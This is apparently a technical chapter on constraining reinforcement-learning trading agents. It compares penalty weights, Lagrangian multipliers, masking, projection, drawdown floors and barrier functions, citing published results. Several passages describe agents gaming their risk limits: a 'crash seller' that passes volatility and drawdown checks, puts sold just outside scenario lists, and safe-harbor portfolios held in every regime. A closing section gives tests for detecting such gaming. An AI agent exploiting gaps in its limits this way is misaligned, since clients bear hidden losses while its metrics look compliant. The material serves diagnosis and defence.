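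The link between penalty weight and limit weakens if the reward subtracts volatility instead of variance. The agent then borrows to the maximum if the weight is below 0.4, the fund's Sharpe ratio, and stays in cash if it is above. All positions score the same at exactly 0.4, so no weight singles out the 62.5% position that a volatility limit of 10% would select.

In the three-policy example, return rises faster as drawdown increases. The first 10 points of drawdown add 4 points of return, and the next 10 add 8. Ramirez and colleagues give a smooth version of this case. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below some ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The answer is x = arcsin ε, but a fixed penalty weight on sin x always gives x = 0 or x = π/2.

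An agent that can randomise between cash and the aggressive policy can reach every point on the straight line between them. For constrained decision processes, there is then a multiplier at which the highest value of the Lagrangian equals the best return within the limit. In the example, that multiplier is λ = 0.6 and the value is 6. But cash, the aggressive policy and every mix of the two also have a Lagrangian of 6 at that multiplier. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that knowing the right multiplier may not reveal the right policy.

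### Why multipliers oscillate

The tie at 0.6 also keeps training from settling. Suppose η is 0.025 and the agent finds the best policy for each value of λ. It starts with the aggressive policy, whose drawdown is 10 points above the limit, so λ rises by 0.25 a round. At λ = 0.75 the agent switches to cash. Its drawdown is now 10 points below the limit, so λ drops to 0.5 and the agent turns aggressive again, and it keeps alternating from then on. Over many rounds it averages a return of 6 and a drawdown of 10, as it should, but the final policy the designer saves is either cash or the aggressive one. A smaller η makes λ swing less, but the policy still alternates.

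Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same behaviour in a task unrelated to finance. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity. If one region's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights are 1, every policy scores the same.

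An agent that keeps updating its multipliers while it works will provably satisfy the limits in the long run, with a return close to the best possible. The proof covers the sequence of policies, not each policy in it. A long-run average may be enough for a limit on energy use or machine time. But it does little for a client whose account falls by 20% this year, even if the agent later holds cash for years to bring the average within the limit.

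Even when a single best policy exists, delays in the policy's response to the multiplier can cause oscillation. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an ordinary Lagrangian method on their task, one multiplier passed its threshold after about 382,000 episodes, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the violation larger.

Peng and colleagues explain this with control theory. A multiplier adds up past violations, so it behaves like an integral controller, which responds to the sum of past errors and tends to overshoot. Suppose the designer requires 99.9% of runs to be safe, and early in training only 60% are. Each update then raises the multiplier by 0.399 times the step size. Once every run is safe, each update lowers it by only 0.001 times the step size, so undoing a single early update takes 399 later ones, during which the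 agent is far too cautious.

Their remedy makes the weight respond directly to the current violation as well as to the running sum, and stops the sum from growing while the violation is very large. In a car-following simulation, this combined method outperformed the penalty and Lagrangian methods they compared it with. Ramirez and colleagues used a similar correction on the cosine problem, where ordinary multiplier updates failed to converge. With the correction, they found the right answer at every limit they tried.

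### Adding the multiplier or the cost so far to the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy has to switch, and train the agent to switch well by including the multipliers in what it observes and varying their values widely. After training, the multipliers keep changing with the agent's actual costs, and the agent responds immediately because it has learned how to act at each value. In effect, each multiplier measures how far the agent is behind on one of its requirements. In a larger test, four regions required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, and all 100 runs met every requirement.

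This makes the average reliable but doesn't change the individual years in the three-policy example. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) addresses individual runs. The agent observes the cost it has accumulated so far, and only a run whose total cost exceeds the limit is penalized, by λ times that total.

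In the three-policy example, the moderate policy now scores 4 and the aggressive one 12 − 20λ. With any weight above 0.4, the moderate policy scores highest, and mixing in some aggressive years lowers the score. A fixed weight can therefore work well if the penalty applies to each run's breach of the limit instead of to all drawdown.

Jiang and colleagues also show what weight is certain to be large enough. The best policy must score at least 4, because the moderate policy does. Its return can't exceed 12, so its average penalty is at most 8. Each breach incurs a penalty of at least 10λ, so the probability of a breach is at most 8/(10λ). A weight of 16 therefore guarantees a probability of 5% or less. That is forty times the weight the example needs, because the bound uses very little information about the available policies.

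The form of the penalty affects what the agent does after a breach. A fixed penalty for every run that exceeds the limit corresponds to a chance constraint, but an agent already past the limit has no further reason to avoid losses. If the penalty is instead λ times the excess over the limit, deeper losses still lower the score. With this penalty, the three-policy agent would need a weight above 0.8.

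In a small grid world, Jiang and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal while passing through no more than about one pit on average. The agents met this limit after about 1,000 episodes. A competing method earned more reward but averaged more than twice the limit. The penalty weight still needed some attention, because a value of 0.001 had almost no effect. The researchers acknowledge that the weight's starting value and minimum may need tuning for each environment.

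### How much tuning a limit saves

Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to find good weights by hand. Their agent had to reach a goal in a video-game arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying off lava 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement. Of the 49 combinations, two produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. They then added a third requirement, not to run out of energy, and none of the 343 combinations worked.

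With limits, the designers could state the percentages directly. The agent met each of five requirements when only one applied at a time. When all five applied together, it satisfied every limit but stopped pursuing the goal. Adding a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, solved this.

A trading agent could fail in the same way, because holding cash satisfies any limit on volatility, drawdown or turnover. The equivalent fix would be to require a minimum return, but this is riskier than requiring an agent to reach a goal, because an agent that can't earn the minimum safely may earn it by selling insurance against crashes. If no policy can meet all the limits, the multipliers keep growing. Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and its performance collapsed unless they capped the multipliers' combined size. Ramirez and colleagues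 suggest treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a warning that the limit may be unattainable.

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simple classification task, in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to the 70% target, with an accuracy of 84%. None of the penalty weights did, and the closest gave an average of 75% and an accuracy of 74%. They concede that a finer search would probably have found a suitable weight.

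In another test, it took seven training runs to find a penalty weight that left about half of a neural network's connections active. A multiplier can reach such a target in one run and adds less than 2% to the training time. But accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so stopping at a poor weight would barely have reduced it.

They also argue that limits improve accountability. Someone reviewing a trading agent can check a stated drawdown limit of 10%, and raising it to 15% is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight from 0.7 to 0.5 can have a larger effect but look like routine tuning.

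### Where fixed penalties do as well

Tessler and colleagues got more mixed results. They trained six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor torque, and compared the learned multiplier with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives the reward, with the torque in brackets. The last column shows the best fixed weight that stayed within the limit.

| Robot | Learned multiplier | Best fixed weight within the limit |
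|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 73 (24.0%) | 12 (2.4%) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,547 (26.7%) | −0.4 (13.9%) |
| Hopper | 1,139 (26.0%) | 866 (15.7%) |
| Ant | 1,032 (15.2%) | 1,012 (16.6%) |
| Walker2d | 592 (25.2%) | 3,364 (24.6%) |
| Humanoid | 606 (24.3%) | None |

The multiplier clearly helped the Swimmer and HalfCheetah, although HalfCheetah ended slightly over the limit. It made little difference for the Ant. The Walker2d agent did nearly six times better with no penalty (a weight of zero), because its ordinary policy already used less than 25% torque. The comparison also puts fixed weights at a disadvantage, because it included none between 0.00001 and 0.1. A designer who spent a few days searching that range might well have found a good value.

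Ramirez and colleagues accept that fixed penalties are simpler, fit standard training software and often give adequate results. They also accept that a policy can satisfy a limit on its training data and break it later, but note that penalties have the same problem. They recommend using limits for requirements and penalties for preferences. Roy (2024), who led the work on the video-game agents, reaches a similar conclusion in a later thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The thesis finds no universal method for specifying rewards and recommends choosing the tool to suit the application.

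### Newer methods and a portfolio test

Recent methods try to keep the convenience of a multiplier without its delays. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a correction that acts only while the policy breaks the limit. The correction is stronger where the cost changes slowly as training adjusts the policy, and weaker where it changes quickly, so that the policy doesn't overshoot.

CSPO was tested against eleven other methods on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, with five runs of each. The table shows five of the tasks, with the reward first and the average cost in brackets. PPO-Lag is the plain Lagrangian method, and EPO is the penalty method, which adapts its penalty during training.

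| Task | CSPO | Plain Lagrangian | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 20.2 (24.6) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 6.4 (24.3) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 25.1 (25.2) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,340 (12.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,102 (10.9) |

CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, while the plain Lagrangian method exceeded it on four. The adaptive penalty exceeded it on only one, by 0.2, and beat the plain Lagrangian method on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Penalties that respond to violations can therefore compete with multipliers, at least on these tasks. Another method, FOCOPS, did better than CSPO on HalfCheetah, earning 2,871 at a cost of 20.3.

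CSPO has a tuning parameter of its own, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.85 for walking and running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. They warn that CSPO works less well when costs are rare or change abruptly, because its estimate of steepness becomes noisy. Market crashes are both rare and abrupt, so the method's advantage might not carry over to a trading agent.

*Augmented Lagrangian Risk-constrained Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization (Student Abstract)* (Enkhsaikhan and Jo, 2025) tested an agent that divided money between assets under a limit on Value-at-Risk. Its training combined a multiplier with a penalty on the square of any excess over the limit.

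| Agent | Yearly return | Violations | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 35.7% | 0 | 0.337 |
| Same basic algorithm, rewarded for return | 40.3% | 154 | 0.285 |
| PPO, rewarded for Sharpe ratio | 26.6% | 187 | 0.223 |
| TRPO, rewarded for Sharpe ratio | 26.8% | 93 | 0.389 |
| BPG, a risk-averse method | 33.0% | 28 | 0.338 |

The constrained agent gave up 4.6 percentage points of return and never broke the limit on the test data. The agents rewarded for their Sharpe ratio broke it often, which suggests that rewarding a risk-adjusted score is a poor substitute for setting a limit.

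These results don't settle whether a multiplier is better than a penalty, because none of the other agents had a penalty on Value-at-Risk. The closest evidence comes from versions of the constrained agent with parts removed. It kept 96% of its performance without the multiplier, 94% without the squared penalty and 89% without either. Enkhsaikhan and Jo don't define this performance figure or name the assets, the test period or the limit in their two-page paper. Their agent also couldn't borrow or sell options, so it had few ways to hide losses where Value-at-Risk doesn't measure them.

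### What a limit cannot express

A limit can only roughly express a preference such as risk aversion. Suppose the share fund's expected return above cash falls from 6.4% to 3.2%, with the same volatility. After retraining, an agent with a weight of 2 on variance cuts its holding from 62.5% to 31%, as a client with a risk aversion of 4 would want. An agent with a volatility limit of 10% still holds 62.5%, because the limit doesn't depend on the expected return.

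If breaching a drawdown limit in an investment contract allows the client to withdraw the money, the limit is a real requirement, and a penalty weight would only approximate it. A designer can use the utility of wealth as the agent's reward and add the contract's limit as a constraint. Training only teaches the agent to respect the limit, so a separate mechanism is needed to block trades that would break it.

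A limit also leaves the proxy unchanged. The crash seller from the section on volatility has an average maximum drawdown of about 1.1% a year, well below a limit of 10%. It exceeds that limit in only about 1.2% of years, so it would also satisfy a chance constraint of 5%. With either limit met, the multiplier falls to zero and the agent trains on profit alone. The crash seller has a higher average profit than ordinary assets.

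## Enforcing the limit on every action

A designer who can't accept any breach of a limit has to control each action before it reaches the market. There are four main ways to do this. Masking removes forbidden actions from the agent's options. Projection changes a forbidden action to the nearest allowed one. A control barrier function forecasts the next loss and allows less risk as the agent nears the limit. The fourth way is to design the policy so that it cannot produce a forbidden action.

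### Masking and projection

Masking suits an agent that picks from a list of actions. Suppose it chooses each day to hold 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its account in shares, and the client allows at most 60%. The mask sets the probabilities of the last two options to zero and scales up the others so they add up to 1.

A mask can also steer the agent towards good actions. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) tested this on three business planning problems. Masks that forced provably optimal actions improved performance considerably, but masks based on overly strict rules of thumb kept the agent from learning the best policy. A trading designer could mask trades inside the no-trade region, where not trading is optimal, and drop the turnover penalty.

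When actions are continuous, such as portfolio weights, designers use projection, which moves a forbidden action to the closest allowed one. Suppose the agent proposes 80% shares, 10% bonds and 10% gold, and shares may not exceed 60%. The closest allowed portfolio, measured by squared differences in the weights, is 60% shares, 20% bonds and 20% gold. This doubles the gold holding, although the agent had no reason to hold more gold. A simpler method replaces any forbidden action with a safe default, such as putting the excess in cash. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a benchmark in which replacement performed best.

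Projection also makes learning harder. Proposals of 70%, 80% and 100% shares, with the rest split equally, all become the same 60/20/20 portfolio and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which proposal was closest to being allowed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". One remedy is an extra training loss that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the executed one.

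The critic, the part of many training algorithms that estimates future reward, should learn from the executed action, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises. Otherwise, when the projection cuts a 100% share position to 60%, the critic attributes the results of the 60% position to the 100% one. If someone later removes the projection, the policy may buy 100%.

All these methods require the designer to know in advance whether an action is allowed. Checking a limit on holdings takes simple arithmetic. A limit on drawdown is harder to check because tomorrow's prices determine whether today's portfolio breaks it.

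### Building the limit into the policy

Many portfolio agents already have some limits built in. Their last step is a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, so the agent can't borrow or bet against an asset. Minimum holdings are also easy to include. If a client requires at least 40% shares and 10% bonds, the designer can reserve those amounts and let the policy divide only the remaining 50%.

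A drawdown limit needs a rule that responds to losses. Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, studied an investor whose wealth W must never fall below a fraction α of its peak M. A drawdown limit of 10% means α = 0.9. The floor αM rises whenever wealth reaches a new peak, and never falls. Their rule is to hold

amount in shares = m × (W − αM)

where W − αM is the surplus above the floor and m is a fixed multiplier. The rest stays in cash.

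To see why the floor holds, call the surplus C and suppose that cash earns nothing. If the share price changes by a fraction r, wealth changes by mCr. Below the peak the floor doesn't move, so

new surplus = C × (1 + m × r)

Each loss reduces the surplus by some percentage, and the agent then cuts its position by the same percentage. If prices move continuously and the agent trades at every instant, each return r is tiny, so 1 + mr is always positive and the surplus never reaches zero. At the peak, a gain also raises the floor, but by less than it raises wealth. *A Note on Long-Term Optimal Portfolios under Drawdown Constraints* (Sekine, 2006) gives an exact formula for the surplus and shows that the surplus is always positive.

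The table follows an account with a 10% drawdown limit and a multiplier of 4.

| Change in share price | Account (dollars) | Floor | Surplus | New amount in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| −10% | 96,000 | 90,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| −10% | 93,600 | 90,000 | 3,600 | 14,400 |
| −10% | 92,160 | 90,000 | 2,160 | 8,640 |

Shares have dropped by 27% and the account by less than 8%. But if three rises of 11.1% then return the share price to its starting level, the account recovers only to about $96,500, because it held fewer shares on the way up.

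Grossman and Zhou proved that investing in proportion to the surplus is optimal for an investor with constant relative risk aversion. Such an investor would keep a constant fraction of total wealth in shares if there were no floor, but the floor makes the surplus the only money the investor can afford to lose. The agent therefore takes the most risk at its peak and the least near the floor, whereas the squared drawdown penalty made it raise its stakes as losses grew.

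*The Numéraire Property and Long-Term Growth Optimality for Drawdown-Constrained Investments* (Kardaras, Obłój and Platen, 2012) shows how to apply the rule to any strategy. The designer treats the strategy as a fund, invests only the surplus in it and keeps the rest in cash. Every strategy that obeys the drawdown limit is equivalent to some unrestricted strategy with this rule applied. An agent could therefore learn the unrestricted strategy while fixed code applies the rule, and this would not exclude any permissible policy.

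However, the limit greatly reduces growth. For the share fund in the section on volatility, the multiplier with the fastest long-run growth is 0.064/0.0256, or 2.5. Without a drawdown limit, the investor would borrow to hold 250% of wealth in shares, and wealth would grow 8% a year faster than cash. According to Kardaras and colleagues, a limit multiplies the best long-run growth above cash by the largest drawdown it allows, so a 10% limit reduces it from 8% to 0.8% a year. A client who suggests 10% because it sounds prudent may not realise how much growth it gives up.

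A short training period can also favour a policy that ignores the floor until reaching it, then sells everything and holds cash forever. With continuous prices, this policy also obeys the limit. Kardaras and colleagues show that, until it reaches the floor, it outperforms the policy that is best in the long run. Training on short episodes gives an agent little reason to avoid being locked out of the market afterwards.

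### When prices jump

The rule fails if the share price drops by 1/m or more before the agent can trade, because the factor 1 + mr in the surplus formula is then zero or negative and no surplus is left. With a multiplier of 4, the critical fall is 25%. A sudden 30% fall at the start of the example would cost 12,000 dollars and leave the account at 88,000, below its floor.

Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, measured this risk for a similar strategy with a predetermined floor. They fitted a model with price jumps to ten years of daily prices for Microsoft and General Motors. With a multiplier of about 5.5 for Microsoft or 6 for General Motors, the strategy had a 5% chance of breaking the floor within five years. The risk rises steeply at higher multipliers, and their formula and estimates give the Microsoft strategy a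 92% chance of breaking the floor at a multiplier of 10.

They also point out a paradox in models without jumps, where a higher multiplier raises expected profit but never breaks the floor. In a simulator with continuous prices, an agent rewarded for profit and free to choose its multiplier would therefore choose the highest one available. With that multiplier, the first large jump in a real market would break the floor.

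In discrete time, the designer can guarantee the limit only by bounding the worst loss between trades. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Drawdown-Modulated Feedback Control in Stock Trading*, proved that, for an agent that doesn't bet against the stock, the limit is certain to hold if and only if, at every step,

amount in shares ≤ (W − αM) / worst one-period loss

This is the same rule with a ceiling on the multiplier. If the worst possible daily fall is 25%, the multiplier can't exceed 4. (The rule may no longer be the best one, though. Klass and Nowicki (2005), in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*, showed that it can lose its long-run growth advantage.)

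The guarantee depends on an accurate figure for the worst loss. Hsieh and Barmish tested the rule on Tesla shares with a 5% drawdown limit, and took the worst loss, 4.9%, from 60 days of prices. Their multiplier of 11.15 put 56% of the account in Tesla when the account was at its peak. A sudden 20% fall in the shares at that point would have caused a drawdown of 11%, more than twice the limit.

No such fall occurred in the next 60 days, and drawdown stayed at about 5%. But the account reached its limit and stopped trading, so it gained only 0.5%, while the same method without a limit gained 13.6%. Hsieh found a similar reduction in returns in the test described earlier. The strategy without restarts lost money, while holding the world share fund gained 10.6%, with a drawdown of 34%.

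### A barrier that relies on recent volatility

A control barrier function replaces the fixed worst loss with a forecast. Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the barrier B as the drawdown limit minus the current drawdown. Each day they require

predicted B tomorrow ≥ 0.9 × B today

so the predicted loss may use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance. For example, if the limit is 20% and the current drawdown is 10%, the predicted drawdown for tomorrow may not exceed 11%. If the agent's trade fails this test, the system projects it onto the nearest trade that passes. The prediction assumes that each stock's return will be its average over the past 20 days minus one standard deviation.

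The barrier again caps exposure in proportion to the surplus, but the multiplier now depends on recent volatility. For the share fund, with a daily volatility of about 1%, the cap is roughly 10 times the surplus, and a one-day fall of about 10% would break the limit. If volatility halves for 20 days, the cap rises to about 21 times the surplus, and a one-day fall of 5% would break the limit. The barrier therefore allows the largest positions at the end of a calm period.

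Orra and colleagues trained agents on stocks from four countries and tested them from January 2024 to September 2025. The barrier helped on the Dow Jones stocks, where removing it increased maximum drawdown from 18.0% to 25.9% and barely changed the return. In Taiwan, however, maximum drawdown averaged 28.4% even with the barrier. Orra and colleagues don't state the limit for their main tests, but the highest they tried in a separate experiment on the Dow stocks was 20%. Besides relying on a forecast, the system caps how many shares of each stock the agent can trade in a day, so the agent may be unable to sell quickly enough.

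### An investment mandate with six rules

A program can check limits on holdings from the portfolio alone, without a forecast. Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, asked whether an agent could learn such limits well enough to obey them without a mask or projection. Their agent divided its money each day among ten exchange-traded funds: five in shares, three in bonds and two in commodities. It couldn't hold cash, borrow or bet against a fund.

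The six rules depended on the market regime. A statistical model labelled each day as bull, bear or crisis based on measures of market stress, using only information available at the time.

| Quantity | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration (sum of squared weights) | at most 0.35 | at most 0.28 | at most 0.40 |
| Shares | 40–80% | 15–50% | at most 30% |
| Bonds | 10–40% | 25–60% | at least 30% |
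| Commodities | no minimum | at least 5% | at least 15% |

No fixed portfolio can satisfy all the rules, because the bull rules require at least 40% in shares and the crisis rules allow at most 30%.

Yıldız and colleagues compared two agents that had no incentive to obey the rules with two that did. One of the agents without an incentive could see the regime. Of the two with an incentive, one had an ordinary reward penalty for violations and the other had a "safety loss".

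1. Draw eight portfolios from the policy's current distribution.
2. Score each portfolio on each rule, close to 1 if it satisfies the rule with a small margin and close to 0 if it clearly breaks it.
3. Multiply the six scores for each portfolio, and average the results over the eight portfolios.
4. Add the negative logarithm of that average, times a fixed weight, to the quantity that training minimises.

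Each rule is a formula in the portfolio weights, so the training algorithm can calculate which weights to change and in which direction. With a reward penalty, the agent must learn this by trial and error from noisy daily returns.

Each agent trained on data from 2005 to 2020 with five random seeds, and the test ran from January 2021 to May 2026. The table also includes two portfolios that involved no learning. One held the ten funds in equal amounts. The other followed a simple projection rule, starting from equal amounts and moving to the nearest portfolio the current regime allowed.

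| Policy | Days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Average loss on worst 5% of days | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 96.2% | 115.7% | 0.76 | 3.08% | 32.2% |
| No safety term, sees regime | 97.9% | 92.2% | 0.69 | 2.73% | 29.4% |
| Reward penalty | 33.4% | 58.7% | 0.74 | 1.82% | 22.9% |
| Safety loss | 4.8% | 39.8% | 0.60 | 1.67% | 25.4% |
| Equal amounts | 7.2% | 69.5% | 0.88 | 1.74% | 20.2% |
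| Projection rule | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 | 1.69% | 21.1% |

The agent trained with the safety loss learned most of the rules. It cut its allocation to shares from 49% in bull markets to 38% in bear markets and 23% in crises, whereas the unconstrained agent that saw the regime raised its allocation from 55% in bull markets to 68% in crises. The remaining breaches were small, typically about 5 percentage points of portfolio weight, compared with about 20 for the unconstrained agents.

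Still, the equal holding, which involves no learning, broke the rules on only 7.2% of days. These were the 97 crisis days, the only days on which the rules forbade it. The agent with the safety loss also did worst in crises, partly because the statistical model and the agent reacted late when the regime changed. It broke the rules on about 25% of crisis days, with large differences between seeds.

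The comparison with the reward penalty is weaker than the gap between 33.4% and 4.8% suggests. Yıldız and colleagues report results for six safety-loss weights but only one penalty weight. At the lowest safety-loss weight, 22.9% of days were in breach, so a better penalty weight might also have narrowed the gap.

They explain the penalised agent's breaches as a trade-off, because shares did well during the test and holding too many was worth the penalty. But the agent had finished training before the test began, so it couldn't have learned from those returns. It may instead have failed to learn the rules because the reward was noisy.

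Obeying the rules also didn't reduce risk on every measure. The more compliant agent had smaller losses on its worst days than the penalised agent, but a lower Sharpe ratio and a slightly larger maximum drawdown. The difference in drawdown is small enough that it could be due to chance. The minimum bond holding probably contributed to the weaker results, since bonds and shares fell together in 2022.

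The projection rule never broke a limit and had a better Sharpe ratio than either constrained agent. Optimising within the limits didn't help either. The portfolios with the best Sharpe ratio in each regime of the training data earned only 31.0% in the test, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.51. All these results leave out trading costs. The training method also adds so much random variation to the agent's actions that the agent learns little about which funds to prefer within each group.

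Yıldız and colleagues accept that real portfolios need a final check on every trade, and suggest that a policy trained with the safety loss would need fewer corrections. That is plausible, but they didn't test the loss and the check together. They also didn't test earlier methods by Winkel and colleagues that build such minimums and maximums into the policy's output.

### The safe-harbor effect

In an earlier version of the experiment, the agent held nearly the same portfolio in every regime. The allowed regions overlapped, so one portfolio could satisfy the rules for several regimes. Yıldız and colleagues call this the "safe-harbor effect".

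A small change to the final rules would create an overlap between the portfolios allowed in a crisis and those allowed at other times. If the crisis limit on shares were 45% instead of 30%, a portfolio of 40% shares, 35% bonds and 25% commodities would be allowed every day. An agent could hold it permanently and comply perfectly, even if the client had expected the agent to become more defensive in a crisis.

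Yıldız and colleagues trained agents on four sets of rules with increasing overlap. As the overlap grew, breaches fell from 4.8% of days to none, but the agents almost stopped responding to the regime: the difference in share holdings between regimes shrank from 26 percentage points to 1. Some of the improvement in compliance came from easier rules, because the region allowed in crises grew from 6% of all possible portfolios to 44%.

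Before training, a designer can check whether a single portfolio satisfies the rules for every regime. If one does, the designer has to decide whether that portfolio is acceptable or the rules fail to express what the client wants. After training, the designer can compare the agent's average holdings in each regime to see whether it holds much the same portfolio in all of them, which a count of breaches can't show.

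### Which limits stop a crash seller

Enforcing a limit on every trade doesn't help if the limit measures the wrong thing. Suppose an agent has 100,000 dollars, its peak so far, and can't borrow. It can invest in the crash seller from the section on volatility, which loses 90% in a crash. The table shows the most the agent could invest under different limits.

| Limit | Largest investment (dollars) | Loss in a crash (dollars) |
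|---|---|---|
| Yearly volatility at most 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Barrier based on the last 20 days | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Six-rule mandate in a bull market, if the crash seller counts as a bond fund | 40,000 | 36,000 |
| Drawdown floor of 90%, multiplier of 4 | 40,000 | 36,000 |
| Loss in a crash scenario at most 10,000 dollars | 11,100 | 10,000 |
| At most 10% of the account | 10,000 | 9,000 |

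The volatility limit fails even with the true odds, because the crash seller's yearly volatility is about 9.9%. The barrier fails because the crash seller made steady gains over the last 20 days, so the forecast for tomorrow is another gain. The drawdown floor is better, but a multiplier of 4 assumes the worst sudden loss is 25%. For an asset that can lose 90%, the multiplier could be at most 1.1.

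The limits in the last two rows work because they don't depend on how likely the crash is. A scenario-loss limit calculates what the current portfolio would lose in each disaster on a list, and blocks any trade that would push one of those losses above a fixed amount. An exposure limit caps the size of the position. For options the agent has sold, it must count the largest possible payout, since their market value can be tiny until the crash happens.

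An agent can still game a scenario-loss limit if the list of scenarios has gaps. Suppose the only scenario is a 20% fall in the share index by the date the options expire. The agent can sell puts that pay out only if the index falls by more than 25%. These lose nothing in the scenario, so the limit allows the agent to sell any number of them. A 40% fall could wipe out the account. The list therefore needs much larger falls as well, and an exposure limit should cover whatever the scenarios miss.

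Limits on single positions have a similar gap, because ten small contracts that all fail in the same crash can lose as much as one large contract. For a portfolio without bets against assets, the version of the rule by Hsieh and Barmish closes it by adding up the worst losses:

sum of (amount in each asset × its worst loss) ≤ W − αM

With a surplus of 10,000 dollars, the agent could hold 20,000 in shares with a worst loss of 25%, and 5,500 in crash selling with a worst loss of 90%. The designer has to set these worst losses by judging what could happen, because an agent will favour any asset whose figure is too low. If the designer can't judge an asset the agent buys without borrowing, the safe figure is 100%.

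Such a limit can also make a variance penalty accurate. For a client with a risk aversion of 4, the penalised score was far too high when the whole account was in the crash seller. With only 11.1% of the account in it and the rest in cash, the score is 0.0657% a month and the certainty equivalent is 0.0653%. The client would be slightly better off with the investment, so the designer doesn't need to ban crash selling altogether.

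## Testing whether a trained policy is gaming its risk terms

A trained policy that serves its client badly may be gaming its reward, or it may have learned poorly. Gaming requires a different reward or tighter limits, while poor learning requires better training. The six tests below help a reviewer tell the two apart. They require a frozen copy of the policy, prices from outside its training data and a full record of its positions.

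### 1. Compare the policy with simple alternatives

One way to test for gaming is to run the policy over the test prices alongside cash, an index fund and a simple rule, such as 60% in the index fund and 40% in cash, charging all of them the same trading costs. The evaluator calculates each one's score under the training reward and its certainty equivalent under the client's utility function, then compares the policy with the best of the simple alternatives.

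| | Higher certainty equivalent | Lower certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Higher training score | No sign of gaming so far | Gaming |
| Lower training score | Good result by luck | Failure to learn |

The move into cash in the first section, which raised the penalised score but left the client worse off, counts as gaming.

One of the alternatives should have about the same volatility as the policy. Otherwise a policy that holds a lot of cash may appear skilled in a falling market. Passing this test proves little if the test period contains no crash, because a policy that sells insurance against crashes will then look good on both numbers.

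### 2. Rule out a failure to learn

An agent can fail even with a correct reward and millions of training steps. Wong and Campajola (2026) demonstrated this in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, using a simple market game. A broker takes the other side of its clients' orders and decides how fast to trade in the open market to offset them. One client has private information about where the price is heading, and others trade at random. The best trading speed has an exact formula, so the researchers could compare it with the agent's choice in every situation.

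They first confirmed that the reward matched the broker's true objective. Without the random clients, the better of two networks came fairly close to the best strategy, with a typical error of 5.5 on a scale from −100 to 100. With the random clients, the best strategy earned 0.13 per episode, while the same type of network lost 7.06 and a network with memory lost 39.2.

These losses are measured in the agents' own training reward, so the agents cannot have been gaming it. Wong and Campajola then looked for the cause.

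- When they trained the simpler network on the correct answers directly, its typical error was only 2.3. They did this without the random clients, so it doesn't prove that the network could represent the best strategy in the harder game.
- The critic, which estimates future reward, could not tell good actions from bad ones. In 120 situations, they compared two trading speeds 20 units apart. The critic preferred the better one 51.7% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.
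- Adding differences of potentials to the reward, calculated from the exact solution, brought no reliable improvement. Ng and colleagues' theorem guarantees that such additions preserve the best policy, but not that the agent will find it.
- Multiplying every reward by 100 lowered the average result from −5.8 to −35.0, although it left the best policy unchanged.

The critic had learned which situations were good but not which actions were. This failure is easy to miss, because the critic still explained about 93% of the variation in total reward in the same setup.

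Few real markets have an exact solution, but a reviewer can build a small test market that has one. For the share fund in the section on volatility, an agent with a weight of 2 on variance should hold 62.5% in shares. If the training method can't find roughly that answer, the behaviour it produces in a more complicated market is poor evidence about the reward. Large differences between random seeds also point to a failure to learn.

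If a good strategy is already available, training can start from it. Wong and Campajola gave an agent the exact strategy for one level of trading costs, halved the costs, and let the agent learn a correction. All five runs improved the result, but on average they closed only 2.2% of the gap to the best strategy for the lower costs.

### 3. Vary the penalty weight and track a different risk measure

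One test for gaming is to retrain the policy at several penalty weights, including zero, and record for each weight the profit, the penalised quantity and at least one risk measure that isn't in the reward.

The penalised quantity provides another check on learning. Suppose policy 1 is the best at weight λ₁ and policy 2 is the best at a higher weight λ₂. Write P for each policy's profit and L for its penalised quantity. Then

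P₁ − λ₁L₁ ≥ P₂ − λ₁L₂ and P₂ − λ₂L₂ ≥ P₁ − λ₂L₁

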